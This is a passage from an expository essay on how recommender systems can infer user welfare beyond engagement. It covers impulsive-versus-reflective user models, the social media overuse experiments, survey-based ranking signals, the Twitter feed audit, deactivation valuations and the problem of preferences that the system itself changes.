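The result depends heavily on that last assumption, which these choices cannot confirm. Without it, the service knows only that between 40% and 70% of viewers prefer the documentary, which is not enough to decide which programme to preselect. Some of the swayed viewers may not have a preference. The method is also easiest to apply to two options and two frames, whereas a feed has thousands of options and many ways of arranging them. The method is most useful for single design decisions, such as whether to set a default.

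Both approaches treat a choice as evidence of welfare if people make it under every presentation tried. But if all of those presentations appear on a phone at midnight, people may choose consistently and still regret the choice in the morning.

### An impulsive self and a reflective self

Kleinberg and colleagues compare the problem to that of a party host whose guest has nearly emptied a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been fine.

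The paper's model divides each user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. For each item, it gives up time it values at *W*, and it gets a benefit *v* as long as it has a use for more. After each item, it still has a use for another with probability *q*. The impulsive self never plans. After each item, it continues to the next with probability *p*, without giving the reflective self a chance to leave. The paper calls *p* the content's "moreishness".

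A session therefore has two parts. The useful part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, with a net benefit of *v* − *W* each. Impulse then prolongs the session by *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which cost time and bring no benefit. Adding the parts gives

session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*).

If the net benefit would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero.

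Suppose a user gets five useful items a session (*q* = 0.8), each worth 1.5, and the time spent on any item is worth 1. The useful items always have a net value of 2.5, and the value of the rest of the session depends on how moreish the content is.

| Chance that impulse prolongs the session (*p*) | Session length | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
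| 0.714 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 (8 if the user came) | 0 (−0.5 if the user came) |

As the company makes its content more moreish, sessions lengthen steadily until the user suddenly quits. Sessions are longest just before that point, where the user gets nothing from the service. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this always happens when only moreishness varies.

The company cannot detect the problem from session lengths. It could also have reached an average of six items without any impulsive viewing, by offering content that stayed useful for longer. The net benefit would then be 3 instead of 1.5.

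Moreish content can also be better. Suppose that as *p* rises from 0, each item's value also rises, from 1.5 to 1.5 + 0.8*p*. At *p* = 0.5, the session has grown from 5 items to 6 and the net benefit from 2.5 to 3.5. Beyond that point, increases in *p* lengthen the session but reduce the benefit. Engagement peaks at nearly 11 items, when the benefit is again zero. A company that tested only small changes near *p* = 0 would correctly find that engagement and satisfaction rose together, and might then rely on engagement long after the relationship had reversed.

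According to the paper, the most engaging content can differ from the best content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may occupy the user for longer with less value per item, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would do. Maximising engagement is therefore fairly safe if no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. More exactly, if *p* never exceeds *a*, and every value lies within *b* of some typical value *v*₀, the user loses at most

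2*bT* + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*),

where *T* is the length of the session that would be best for them. With *v*₀ at 1.5, *T* at 5, *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0.05, the loss is at most 0.67, in a session that could be worth about 2.5. If *a* is 0.5, the limit on the loss rises to 2.05, which guarantees very little.

A company does not know these quantities in advance, but the paper suggests ways to learn about them. One is to insert a suggested break in the feed. Users who still want more will carry on, while those who stayed only on impulse are likely to leave, so if many users leave at the break, that suggests the content is moreish. Autoplay can provide a similar test. If switching it on raises viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish. Longer sessions are also a warning sign if fewer people are visiting. Companies can also ask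 users directly, as researchers auditing Twitter's feed did.

A change that helps meet one condition can make another harder to meet. Offering more options makes it more likely that people see something they value, but each extra thumbnail is another chance to trigger an impulse. If each thumbnail independently has a 10% chance of doing so, a row of six has a 47% chance of triggering at least one. In Kleinberg and colleagues' examples, the number of options that maximises engagement tends to be higher than the number that is best for the user, though they also construct a case where it is lower.

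The model leaves out habits and assumes that users can estimate how much they gain from the service overall. It also defines welfare by the reflective self's preferences. That is plausible for eating crisps, but a stern reflective self can be wrong, for example when it counts an hour of silly videos after a funeral as wasted.

### How much use people would not have chosen in advance

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) measured the problem in a 2020 experiment. Adverts on Facebook and Instagram recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones. Each participant installed an app that recorded every five seconds which program was on the screen. The study covered Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

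The researchers assigned two treatments at random, independently of each other. One group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Another group could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day and which most of them could not override immediately.

The payment reduced use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. In the three weeks after it ended, the paid group still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others, and in the following three weeks 12 minutes less. This lasting reduction is evidence of habit.

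The limits participants set on their own app use reduced it by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks, although nobody paid them to set limits. On average, people would give up $4.20 to keep the feature for three weeks. Someone with perfect self-control would have no reason to pay for such limits, so Allcott and colleagues take this as evidence that people expected to use the apps more than they wished.

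The paper's main estimate, that self-control problems cause 31% of use, comes from combining these results with a model. In the model, people act in the moment as if an hour of use were worth a fixed amount more than they judged it to be in advance. Use also builds a habit, which fades at a constant rate and makes later use more appealing. The researchers assume that the limits removed self-control problems entirely, so they put the direct effect of those problems at 22 minutes a day. Over the long run, habit raises this to 48 minutes, which is 31% of use.

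The assumption that limits removed the whole problem is conservative, because if they removed only part of it, the problem is larger than estimated. Other assumptions, such as a straight-line relationship between price and use, could make the estimate too high or too low. The surveys also guided participants through setting limits that matched their stated ideal, and the researchers expect that offering the feature alone would have had a smaller effect.

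Participants predicted quite accurately that the payment would reduce their use after it ended, so they knew about the habit. Yet people who knew the payment was coming hardly cut down beforehand to make it easier to earn. Their response was only 12% of the model's prediction for people who fully account for habit. Their choice to keep scrolling each evening was therefore a poor guide to whether they wanted the resulting habit.

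*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief by the same researchers, keeps the 31% estimate but stresses how much people differ. Self-control problems account for less than 10 minutes of daily use for 22% of participants, and for more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that discounted everyone's viewing time by a third would be wrong about both groups.

People can overuse something and still be much better off with it than without it. The brief estimates the loss from overuse at $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across American users. It also cites other estimates that a single platform benefits American consumers by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

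The sample included no one under 18 and did not represent American adults. Allcott and colleagues note that the 31% figure rises when they reweight the sample to match the national population. The experiment also took place early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common, so the figure may not apply to current feeds.

Under Bernheim and Rangel's rule, much of this evidence would produce no ranking, because people's choices conflict. They choose less use in advance and more in the moment. Allcott and colleagues can measure overuse only because they count the advance choice as the true one. By the same standard, the 2026 brief classes a feature as addictive, rather than merely engaging, if users would reject it when choosing in advance. A company could apply the standard by giving more weight to choices people make in advance, such as setting time limits, subscribing and saving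 videos for later, than to what they do at the end of a long session.

### Choosing in order to train the feed

Even a well-informed and self-controlled person may click on things for reasons other than wanting them. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player and varied both what participants knew about its recommendation algorithm and how their behaviour would affect what they got later. They conclude that people commonly adapt their behaviour to shape future recommendations. In a follow-up survey, nearly half of participants said they did this on real services, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid being shown too much of it.

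Someone who enjoys one cooking video a week may skip the next two for fear of being shown nothing else. An algorithm that treats every skip as dislike will underestimate how much they enjoy cooking videos. The skip is evidence of the mix of videos the person wants, not of whether they like the one they skipped. The survey evidence is self-reported, so it does not show how many clicks this affects.

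Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks when a user benefits from training a system that maximises engagement. In his model, tempting items hold everyone's attention for longer than the other kind, but some users benefit more from the other kind. A user's reflective self decides whether to engage with each item, and the impulsive self decides for how long. To receive more of what they value, users have to refuse tempting items that would have benefited them somewhat.

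If enough users share the same taste, the algorithm will adapt to them easily. Otherwise, refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. If the better item is worth *B* to the user and the tempting one *A*, their horizon must exceed

*B*/(*B* − *A*) interactions.

With *B* at 10 and *A* at 8, the user has to look more than 5 interactions ahead. If *A* is 9, they have to look more than 10 ahead. Users with shorter horizons engage with whatever they are shown, and the algorithm keeps supplying the tempting items.

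The required foresight falls if the service provides a way to signal disinterest at a small cost, such as an extra click. The user can then press the button and still watch some of the tempting items while the algorithm learns, instead of refusing them all. The horizon must now exceed

(*B* − *rA* + *c*)/(*B* − *A*),

where *c* is the cost of the signal and *r* is the time the better item holds the user's attention, divided by the time the tempting one does. If the better item holds attention half as long and the signal costs 1, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. A cheaper signal reduces it further.

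This result is theoretical, and it assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has learned how each type of user behaves. It still has a useful practical implication. If people have a separate, reliable way to give the system instructions, they have less need to steer it through what they watch, so their viewing becomes better evidence of what they enjoy. But if they press a "show me less of this" button and nothing changes, they will go back to skipping videos they like.

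### Using return visits to infer benefit

Some designers treat return visits as better evidence, because coming back tomorrow seems more deliberate than watching one more clip tonight. In the two-selves model, the reflective self alone decides whether to visit, so a visit shows that the user expects to gain something, but not how much. The user in the earlier example visits whether the session is worth 2.5 or 0.17.

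A team at Meta, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to extract more from the timing of visits. They assume that each session makes further visits more likely in two ways. Impulse produces a large effect that fades quickly, and real benefit produces an effect that fades slowly. The rate at which a user visits is then

*μ* + the sum over past sessions of (*α*₁*β*₁e^(−*β*₁*s*) + *α*₂*β*₂e^(−*β*₂*s*)),

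where *μ* is the user's ordinary rate of visiting and *s* is the time since the session. Each *α* is the number of extra visits that a session directly triggers, through impulse (1) or benefit (2), and each *β* is how fast that effect fades.

Suppose a session produces 0.4 extra visits in total through impulse, fading at a rate of 1 per day, and 0.2 through benefit, fading at 0.1 per day. Immediately after the session, impulse raises the visiting rate by 0.4 a day and benefit raises it by only 0.02. The two effects are equal after about 3.3 days, and by the tenth day almost all of the remaining effect comes from benefit. Because the effects fade at different speeds, an analyst with enough data can separate them, identify which kinds of content produce the lasting effect, and rank items by that effect alone.

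Agarwal and colleagues prove that the separation is possible under mild conditions. In tests on synthetic data, they found that recommendations based on estimated benefit served users much better than recommendations based on engagement. They have not shown that real impulses fade faster than real benefits, and they state that they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

This is a serious gap, because habits can last for weeks. In the 2020 experiment, the researchers paid people to use the apps less, and those people were still using them less up to six weeks after the payments stopped. The experiment measured minutes of use, not visits, but if the habit of visiting fades as slowly, an analyst using the timing method would mistake habit for benefit. Content that formed strong habits would then rise in the ranking. Not all habits are harmful, but the timing of visits does not distinguish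 someone who is glad to return to a language app every morning from someone who wishes they could stop.

People also return for reasons unrelated to the content. A notification or a link from a friend can bring someone to the service without much of a decision. Others stay because leaving alone would cut them off, and they may visit every day while wishing the platform did not exist. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Leonardo Bursztyn and others in which social media benefited users when they were considered in isolation, but its overall effect was negative once the researchers counted the costs to non-users.

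To test for habit, a company could pay a random group of users to stay away for, say, two months, then stop the payments and send no notifications. If people then came back to a particular kind of content, that would be better evidence of its value than continued use by people who had never stopped. The break would need to be long enough for the habit to fade, and even then some users would return only because their friends were still there.

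## When stated valuations are evidence of welfare

Users usually know whether they are glad to have returned to a service, but their return visits don't show it. In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) argued that designers should listen to what users say about recommendations as well as observe what they do. They hoped that recommenders could then support the life a user wants to lead. For example, someone trying to eat more healthily may want meal suggestions that their past orders would not predict.

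Stated valuations are good evidence of welfare if people understand the question, are able to judge, have no reason to distort their answers, and use a standard that the system has not changed. The respondents must also include people the system served badly. A deployed system can undermine any of these conditions because it influences what people are used to and who remains to answer.

### Four kinds of question

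Item ratings are about a single video, post or product. Facebook has asked users whether a post was worth their time and whether they want to see more or fewer posts like it. A thumbs-up under a chat assistant's answer is similar. The same person can answer the two Facebook questions differently. Someone who has watched an excellent documentary about a famine may consider the time well spent but not want to see anything else like it that evening.

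Satisfaction surveys cover a whole visit or the whole service. Some platforms ask about a visit at the start of the next one, which gives people time to reflect but misses anyone who never comes back.

A company can also ask people for their verdict later, once they know how things turned out. A borrower can judge a loan better after a year of repayments than on the day the money arrives. Even a short delay can matter. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content".

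Economists ask people for the most they would pay for something or the least they would accept to give it up. In a common method, participants name the smallest payment they would accept to leave a service for a month, and a computer draws an offer at random. If the offer is at least as high as the sum they named, they receive the full offer and leave. Otherwise, they stay. If someone values the month at $50, naming $70 would not raise the offer, and they would miss a good deal if it fell between $50 and $70. Honest answers therefore serve participants best, but the sums are hard to compare between people because a rich student may demand more than a poor one to give up the same benefit.

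### From a few answers to a ranking

Most people never see a survey, and nobody fills one out for every video. YouTube therefore trains a model on the answers it receives to predict how everyone else would answer.

A company can predict viewers' survey answers in much the same way as it predicts clicks. It asks a question after a random sample of viewings and records the answer together with facts about the viewer, the video and what the viewer did. It fits a model to those records and uses it to predict the answer for every candidate video. The company can rank videos by that prediction alone or, more commonly, add it to the predictions of engagement with a weight it chooses.

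*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop at which people from seven large platforms compared their methods. Five of the platforms were already using models that predict users' answers to survey questions. One platform said its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless.

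Predictions this weak are poor guides to any one person's answer, but they can still improve a ranking because it chooses among so many items. If the predictions follow a bell curve and the answers rise with them in a straight line, a feed that showed only the tenth of items with the highest predictions would raise the average answer by about 0.35 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers typically vary). Perfect predictions would raise it by 1.75. The gain may be uneven, since several platforms found that the same model worked better for some subjects and users than for others.

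Using the model can also make it out of date. Suppose viewers who finish a video usually rate it highly, so the model learns to predict high ratings for videos that people finish. Once the ranking favours videos with high predicted ratings, creators have a reason to make short clips that withhold the ending, and viewers finish more videos without liking them more. The company will notice only if it keeps surveying a random sample and compares the new answers with the predictions.

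Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a more modest use of surveys. Platforms collect far fewer survey answers than clicks, so they could keep tuning on engagement and use the answers to check whether doing so is safe. If changes that raise engagement tend to lower reported satisfaction, the platform should rely on engagement less.

### Weighing clicks with one trusted signal

A company with logs of many kinds of behaviour but few clear statements from users can use those statements to estimate how well the behaviour indicates what users value. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, did this with Twitter's notifications, which recommended tweets to users. Users could press "See less often" on a notification, and the researchers assumed that nobody who pressed it valued the tweet. They call this trusted signal the anchor. In their model, whether the user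 values a tweet is a hidden yes-or-no variable, and the objective is the probability that the user values the tweet, given everything the user did.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the anchor works. Suppose users value half of all notifications and press the button on 1% of them. All the presses must come from the half they do not value, so the press rate in that half is 2%. If pressing depends only on whether the user values the tweet, then for any behaviour

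share of tweets not valued = press rate after that behaviour / 2%.

If users press the button on only 0.2% of the tweets they reply to, then 10% of those tweets were ones they did not value, so a reply implies a 90% chance that the user valued the tweet.

Clicks need more care, because people often open a tweet to find out whether they dislike it, and opening an unwelcome tweet may make them more likely to press the button. Suppose the press rate after a click is 1.4%. The formula would imply that users do not value 70% of the tweets they click on, which would make a click a bad sign. But if users press the button on 4% of the unwelcome tweets they open, the correct share is 1.4/4, or 35%.

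To separate these effects, the researchers compared notifications Twitter sent at random with ones an algorithm chose. They assumed that users valued none of the random notifications and half of the chosen ones. In the example, if people clicked on 21% of the random notifications and 30% of the chosen ones, clicks on unwelcome tweets would account for 10.5 of those 30 percentage points, which gives the 35%.

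In the real data, which covered millions of users over three days, the correction raised the chance that a user valued a tweet, as implied by a click, from 32% to 65%. Watching a video implied a 77% chance, clicking on a link 84% and replying 93%. The model also accounted for combinations that a designer would struggle to set by hand. A long stay in the app implied a 91% chance of value if the user had opened the notification from their phone's home screen, but only 64% if they were already in the app when they clicked.

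There is some reason to doubt the 93% for replies because, as the paper points out, people may reply to a tweet that has made them angry. A user who enjoys an argument, or cannot resist one, may reply without pressing "See less often", and the model will then count the reply as strong evidence of value. The anchor largely determines what "value" means here. The paper also acknowledges that the comparison with random notifications is rough, because if Twitter had previously tuned its algorithm for clicks, people would click more on the chosen tweets for reasons other than value.

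Milli, Belli and Hardt tested whether the model's results made sense together, for instance whether a favourite counted for more than a click. They suggested further tests, such as checking the results against users' survey answers and watching whether more people complain or leave once the objective is in use, but did not report the outcome of either.

### What Twitter users said about their feeds

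Milli, Carroll and colleagues later put the question directly to 806 American users in a February 2023 audit of Twitter's main feed, reported in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, so they could not choose their predictions after seeing the results.

Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets from their personalised feed, which Twitter ranked by predicted engagement. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. Participants then read the two sets shuffled together. For each tweet, they reported the emotions they thought the author was expressing, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They answered further questions about political tweets.

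The table gives the average difference between the engagement feed and the newest-first feed, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with newest-first |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' view of their own political opponents | −0.17 |
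| Wanting to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement feed. By that measure it was clearly better, but when asked, users rated it only slightly better overall and worse for political tweets, whose authors expressed more anger (up by 0.75). The newest-first feed reflects users' own decisions about whom to follow, so those decisions alone do not explain the extra anger. They may explain even less than the comparison suggests, because people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has already shown them.

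The researchers then built a third feed from the answers. They gave each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets a score of 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement feed.

Most of that improvement came from removing views the reader disagreed with. The feed had fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much hostility towards the other side as before. It did not significantly improve readers' opinions of their opponents. A feed built from stated preferences may therefore be more pleasant to read and still confirm what its readers already believe. The researchers also tested a version that added a value of their own to the users' answers, by choosing the less hostile tweet when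 two were equally wanted. Hostility then fell sharply without increasing readers' exposure to their own side.

This part of the study was exploratory and drew on a very small pool of tweets. An algorithm had selected half of them for their predicted engagement, so polite tweets from the other political side may have been scarce. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

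The audit describes the algorithm of February 2023, before the company renamed the service X, and is weak evidence of how X ranks posts today. Paul Bouchaud and colleagues audited Twitter's algorithm in the same period and also found that it favoured emotional tweets. It is less clear whether such differences have lasting effects. Andrew Guess and colleagues moved Facebook and Instagram users to a newest-first feed for three months in 2020 and found no significant effect on hostility between political camps, although people spent less time on both services.

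### When the system shapes the answer

The audit took people's answers at face value, which is reasonable for a comparison made in one sitting. Doing so is riskier when a company collects answers over years from people who use its system throughout.

Small differences in wording can change people's answers. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that people answered quite differently when asked whether a post angered them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get answers below 4 on a five-point scale. YouTube at one point used a scale with one negative option and four positive ones, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding", to separate videos people merely liked from those they loved.

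Whoever writes a survey question chooses part of the objective. A company can try several wordings and keep the one that supports a decision it already favours. According to Cunningham and colleagues, former Facebook employees have claimed that the company asked whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. That may have been a sensible way to defend an unpopular policy, but a survey question chosen this way provides poor independent evidence for the policy.

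Stated preferences also depend on how the question is asked. In research reviewed by Kanwal and Tran, people expressed different preferences when asked to choose between options, rate them or price them. In a classic experiment, more people favoured a medical treatment when they read its survival rate than when they read its death rate, though the odds were identical. Kanwal and Tran conclude that asking people for their preferences is itself an intervention, since people often work out what they prefer while answering. A viewer who has to say every evening whether the last hour was worthwhile may begin to watch differently.

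Surveys also miss people who have left. Suppose 70 of a service's 100 users rate it 4 out of 5 and the other 30 rate it 2, for an average of 3.4. The company then makes a change that annoys everyone. The 30 leave, and the remaining 70 lower their rating to 3.8. The average rises from 3.4 to 3.8, although nobody who stayed is happier. To avoid this error, the company would have to sample from everyone who used the service before the change, and seek responses from those who left by emailing them or offering a small payment.

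Ratings can also rise because people have come to expect less. Economists have models in which expectations determine what counts as a gain or a loss, and something similar could happen with a feed. Suppose viewers rate a feed at 3 plus the difference between its quality and the quality they are used to. If its quality has long been 6, they rate it 3. When the company cuts the quality to 4, ratings drop to 1 and slowly recover to 3 as viewers adjust. If the company then raises the quality to 5, ratings jump to 4, which is higher than the original rating even though the feed is worse than it was at the start.

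Under this rule, the low ratings during the cut outweigh the high ones that follow, so adding up every rating from the beginning would not mislead the company, but starting the survey after the cut would. The company can partly guard against this by showing the same old clips to people who have used different versions of the feed. If one group rates those clips more highly, its standards or tastes have changed, and the company should not read a rise in that group's other ratings as an improvement in the videos.

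### Money to leave, and money to close the service

Asking people to value something in money encourages them to answer carefully, but they can only price what they know. Regular users of a social network, for example, may have little idea what a month without it would be like. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this by having a random group of Facebook users deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections.

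People who left Facebook for four weeks spent less time online and more time on other things, including watching television alone and seeing friends and family. They reported greater well-being, knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Afterwards, they used Facebook much less than the comparison group and put a lower value on it than they would have without the break.

The researchers suggest that the usual valuations may therefore overstate what Facebook is worth to its users. One plausible reason is that people learned that life without it was better than they had expected, in which case the later valuation is better informed. But a month away also weakens habits and may change tastes, so the two valuations may reflect somewhat different preferences. People also knew less about the news after the month away, but they may not notice this and so may not account for it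 when they name a price or report how happy they are.

Even a well-informed valuation depends on what other people are doing. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 study of American college students who used TikTok or Instagram, which used a version of the random-offer method. Students first stated how much they would need to be paid to leave the service for four weeks while everyone else stayed. On average, TikTok users wanted $55 and Instagram users $47. By the usual reasoning, both services were making their users considerably better off.

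The researchers then asked about a plan to deactivate the accounts of all participating students at the university, including the respondent's own. Now the average TikTok user would pay $24 for this to happen, and the average Instagram user would pay $6. Overall, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay something for it.

These answers are consistent if being left out is worse than taking part. Suppose a student's welfare is zero in a world without TikTok, −$24 when everyone uses it, and −$79 when the student is the only one off it. The student then needs −24 − (−79) = $55 to leave alone, but will pay $24 to have everyone leave. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. Each student is making the best choice available given what the others do, so the trap requires no lapse of self-control.

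Companies can also raise a valuation in a troubling way, by making life without their service worse. This raises the sum people demand to leave a service on their own just as much as making the service more enjoyable does. The researchers give the example of Apple's iPhone, which shows messages from Android phones in green bubbles, making it obvious who does not own an iPhone. An objective based on that sum would reward this kind of design.

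The averages cover only the users who agreed to take part in the deactivation study, which was 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users who began the survey. Those who refused may value the services more. But some refused because they did not want to be off while their friends were on, and 39% of those who refused the Instagram study still said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The students were also judging an unfamiliar plan, which in Instagram's case they thought had about a 45% chance of going ahead. Those who thought the plan more likely valued the services even less, so doubt about it probably made the averages overstate how much students value the services.

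Dislike of technology companies or of other people's phone use does not seem to explain the TikTok result, though students might still disapprove of social media in particular. The researchers ran the same experiment with map and navigation apps. Students valued these less when asked about everyone losing them, but the value stayed large and positive.

### Why companies should still ask

Survey answers are imperfect, but many of their faults differ from those of clicks. A small share of users produces a large share of clicks, whereas a company can survey a random sample. People click on impulse, but when they answer a survey they have a moment to think and may exaggerate how much they like material they think is good for them. When both measures favour a change, one of these faults is less likely to be responsible, provided the system has not also changed the people answering. When the measures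 disagree, as they did over political tweets, the company learns that engagement is a poor guide in that area.

Surveys can improve a ranking in practice too. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to its "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Several platforms at the workshop said at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term user retention, though Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

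Specific questions are far more useful than broad ones for everyday decisions. Changes to ranking can noticeably affect how many people report particular experiences, such as unwanted messages from strangers, but they typically shift general well-being by less than 0.05 standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a company needs answers from about 6,300 people in each of two groups, and for 0.01 it needs about 157,000 in each. A 2018 survey of 100,000 Facebook users found that a major change to the ranking had made no difference to their general well-being after six months. The survey could still have missed harm, because ranking also influences what publishers produce, and their posts reach users in both groups of the experiment.

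## Deciding which preferences count when the system changes them

A reader installs a news app. She would rate a long article at 6 out of 10 and a short video clip at 3, so she reads the article. The app shows her a lot of clips, and a year later she rates the clip at 8 and the article at 2, so she watches the clip.

| | Article | Clip | What she picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the app | 6 | 3 | Article |
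| A year later | 2 | 8 | Clip |

The app's log shows the user's satisfaction rising from 6 to 8 when she switches from an article to a clip. The switch is a loss by her earlier preferences, under which the article is worth 6 and the clip 3, but a gain by her later ones, under which the article is worth 2 and the clip 8. The example assumes that she is well informed, answers honestly and isn't acting on impulse, so that only her preferences have changed.

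Now suppose the same numbers describe a student using a tutoring program. At the start he rates an hour of computer games at 6 and an hour of mathematics at 3. A year later he rates the games at 2 and the mathematics at 8. Many people who feel uneasy about the reader would be delighted for the student. Since the ratings are the same in both cases, something other than the ratings must distinguish them.

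Economists have mostly avoided this problem by assuming that preferences are fixed. Von Weizsäcker (2013), in *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences*, suggests that they have held on to this assumption so firmly because they judge an economy by how well it satisfies people's preferences. If the economy also changes those preferences, the standard they use to judge it depends on the economy itself.

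### Keeping the earlier preferences

One way to stop a system from changing the standard it is judged by is to use the preferences people had before they encountered it. A designer would record people's ratings when they sign up and use them to score whatever they watch later. The economist Dorothea Braithwaite took this approach to advertising in 1928, arguing that adverts lead people to buy extra units for more than those units are really worth to them. By her original ratings, the reader has lost 3 points, and the app cannot improve the result by making her fonder of clips.

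But the student has lost 3 points too. A school that could serve only the tastes its pupils arrived with would have to give up much of its teaching.

Preferences can also stop counting once a person no longer has them. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit considers someone who wanted above all to be a poet when he was young and no longer wants to. Few people think he should now write poems for the sake of his younger self. Parfit distinguishes wishes we want fulfilled only if we still have them, such as a wish to swim later tonight, from wishes we want fulfilled even if we lose them. The young man's wish to be a poet may have been of the second kind.

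A designer could ask the reader directly, "If you stopped enjoying long articles, would you still want us to show you some?" If she says yes, her old rating of 6 still counts to some extent after her taste changes; otherwise, it no longer counts.

Ratings are hard to inflate once recorded, but a company can choose when to record them. If it waits until the end of the first month, the app has already had a month to influence the answers. People who have used similar apps for ten years have no preferences to record that are unaffected by those apps. Old ratings also don't cover items that did not exist at the time.

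### Trusting the later preferences

The later self has to live with the result, and has usually tried both options. Von Weizsäcker describes "preference entrepreneurs", who launch products that most people would have rejected in advance but come to regard as improvements. If earlier preferences always took priority, nobody could launch such products.

The best-known objection, from the philosopher Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983), is that satisfied wants are poor evidence that people's options are good if their wants shrink to fit those options. Elster calls a preference adaptive when people unintentionally stop wanting what they cannot have, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want something else.

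The economist Amartya Sen makes the same point about people in poverty, who may learn to be content with very little. He discusses a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which widowers were far more likely than widows to report poor health, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region.

If the app had almost stopped offering long articles, the reader's rating of 2 might be sour grapes. The company could test this by putting good articles back into the feeds of a random group of readers for several months. If their ratings climbed back towards 6, the shortage had probably lowered them. If the ratings stayed at 2, the result would be harder to interpret, because some adaptation may be permanent. Sour grapes cannot explain why the clip's rating rose from 3 to 8, which looks more like an acquired taste.

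Later ratings are the easiest to inflate of all the measures considered here. Suppose a clip costs the company a penny to supply and an article costs a pound, and that readers will come to rate either at 8 with enough exposure. The company will get readers to like clips, and an objective based on later ratings will score this as highly as getting them to like articles.

### Requiring both selves to agree

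A more cautious designer could count a change as an improvement only if the person prefers the new outcome by both her earlier and her later preferences. The designer then doesn't have to decide whether an 8 from the later self outweighs a 6 from the earlier one. If the app had led the reader to a documentary that she rated at 7 before and 9 afterwards, the change would count as an improvement, because 7 is higher than the article's old rating of 6 and 9 is higher than its new rating of 2. The move to the clip is neither an improvement nor a loss by this test.

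In *Advertising and Welfare*, the economists Dixit and Norman (1978) applied the idea to advertising. They concluded that a market produces too much taste-changing advertising, even when the amount is judged by the tastes people have after seeing it.

For example, suppose a monopoly makes a product for £6 a unit and sells 100 units at £10. It then spends £30 on adverts, raises the price to £10.50 and sells 102 units, so its profit rises from £400 to £429. But £50 of its extra income comes from charging 50p more for the 100 units people would have bought anyway, which leaves the buyers £50 poorer. The only new benefit comes from the two extra units. Judged by buyers' tastes before the adverts, these are worth at most £10 each, or £8 more in total than they cost to make. Judged by their tastes afterwards, they are worth a little over £10.50 each, or about £9 more in total than they cost. Either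 way, the £30 campaign produced less than £10 of benefit.

Once viewers are keener to watch, a free video service can show them more adverts per hour, including in the hours they would have watched anyway. This has an effect similar to raising a price.

This calculation leaves out any extra enjoyment of the first 100 units. Franklin Fisher and John McGowan objected that buyers may value the prestige that adverts give a product. If the campaign made each of those units worth £1 more to its owner, the £100 gain would easily outweigh the waste. But counting that gain means comparing satisfaction before and after the campaign, the same kind of comparison that gives the rise from 6 to 8 in the app's log.

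Shapiro (1980), in a comment also titled *Advertising and Welfare*, identified a different gap in the original analysis, which assumes that the people who bought the product before the campaign are also the ones who value it most afterwards. Suppose there is one concert ticket, which Ann values at £10 and Ben at £9. After an advert, Ben values it at £14 and buys it instead of Ann. Judged by the later tastes, this change of buyer is a gain of £4, but an analysis that looks only at the total number of tickets sold misses it.

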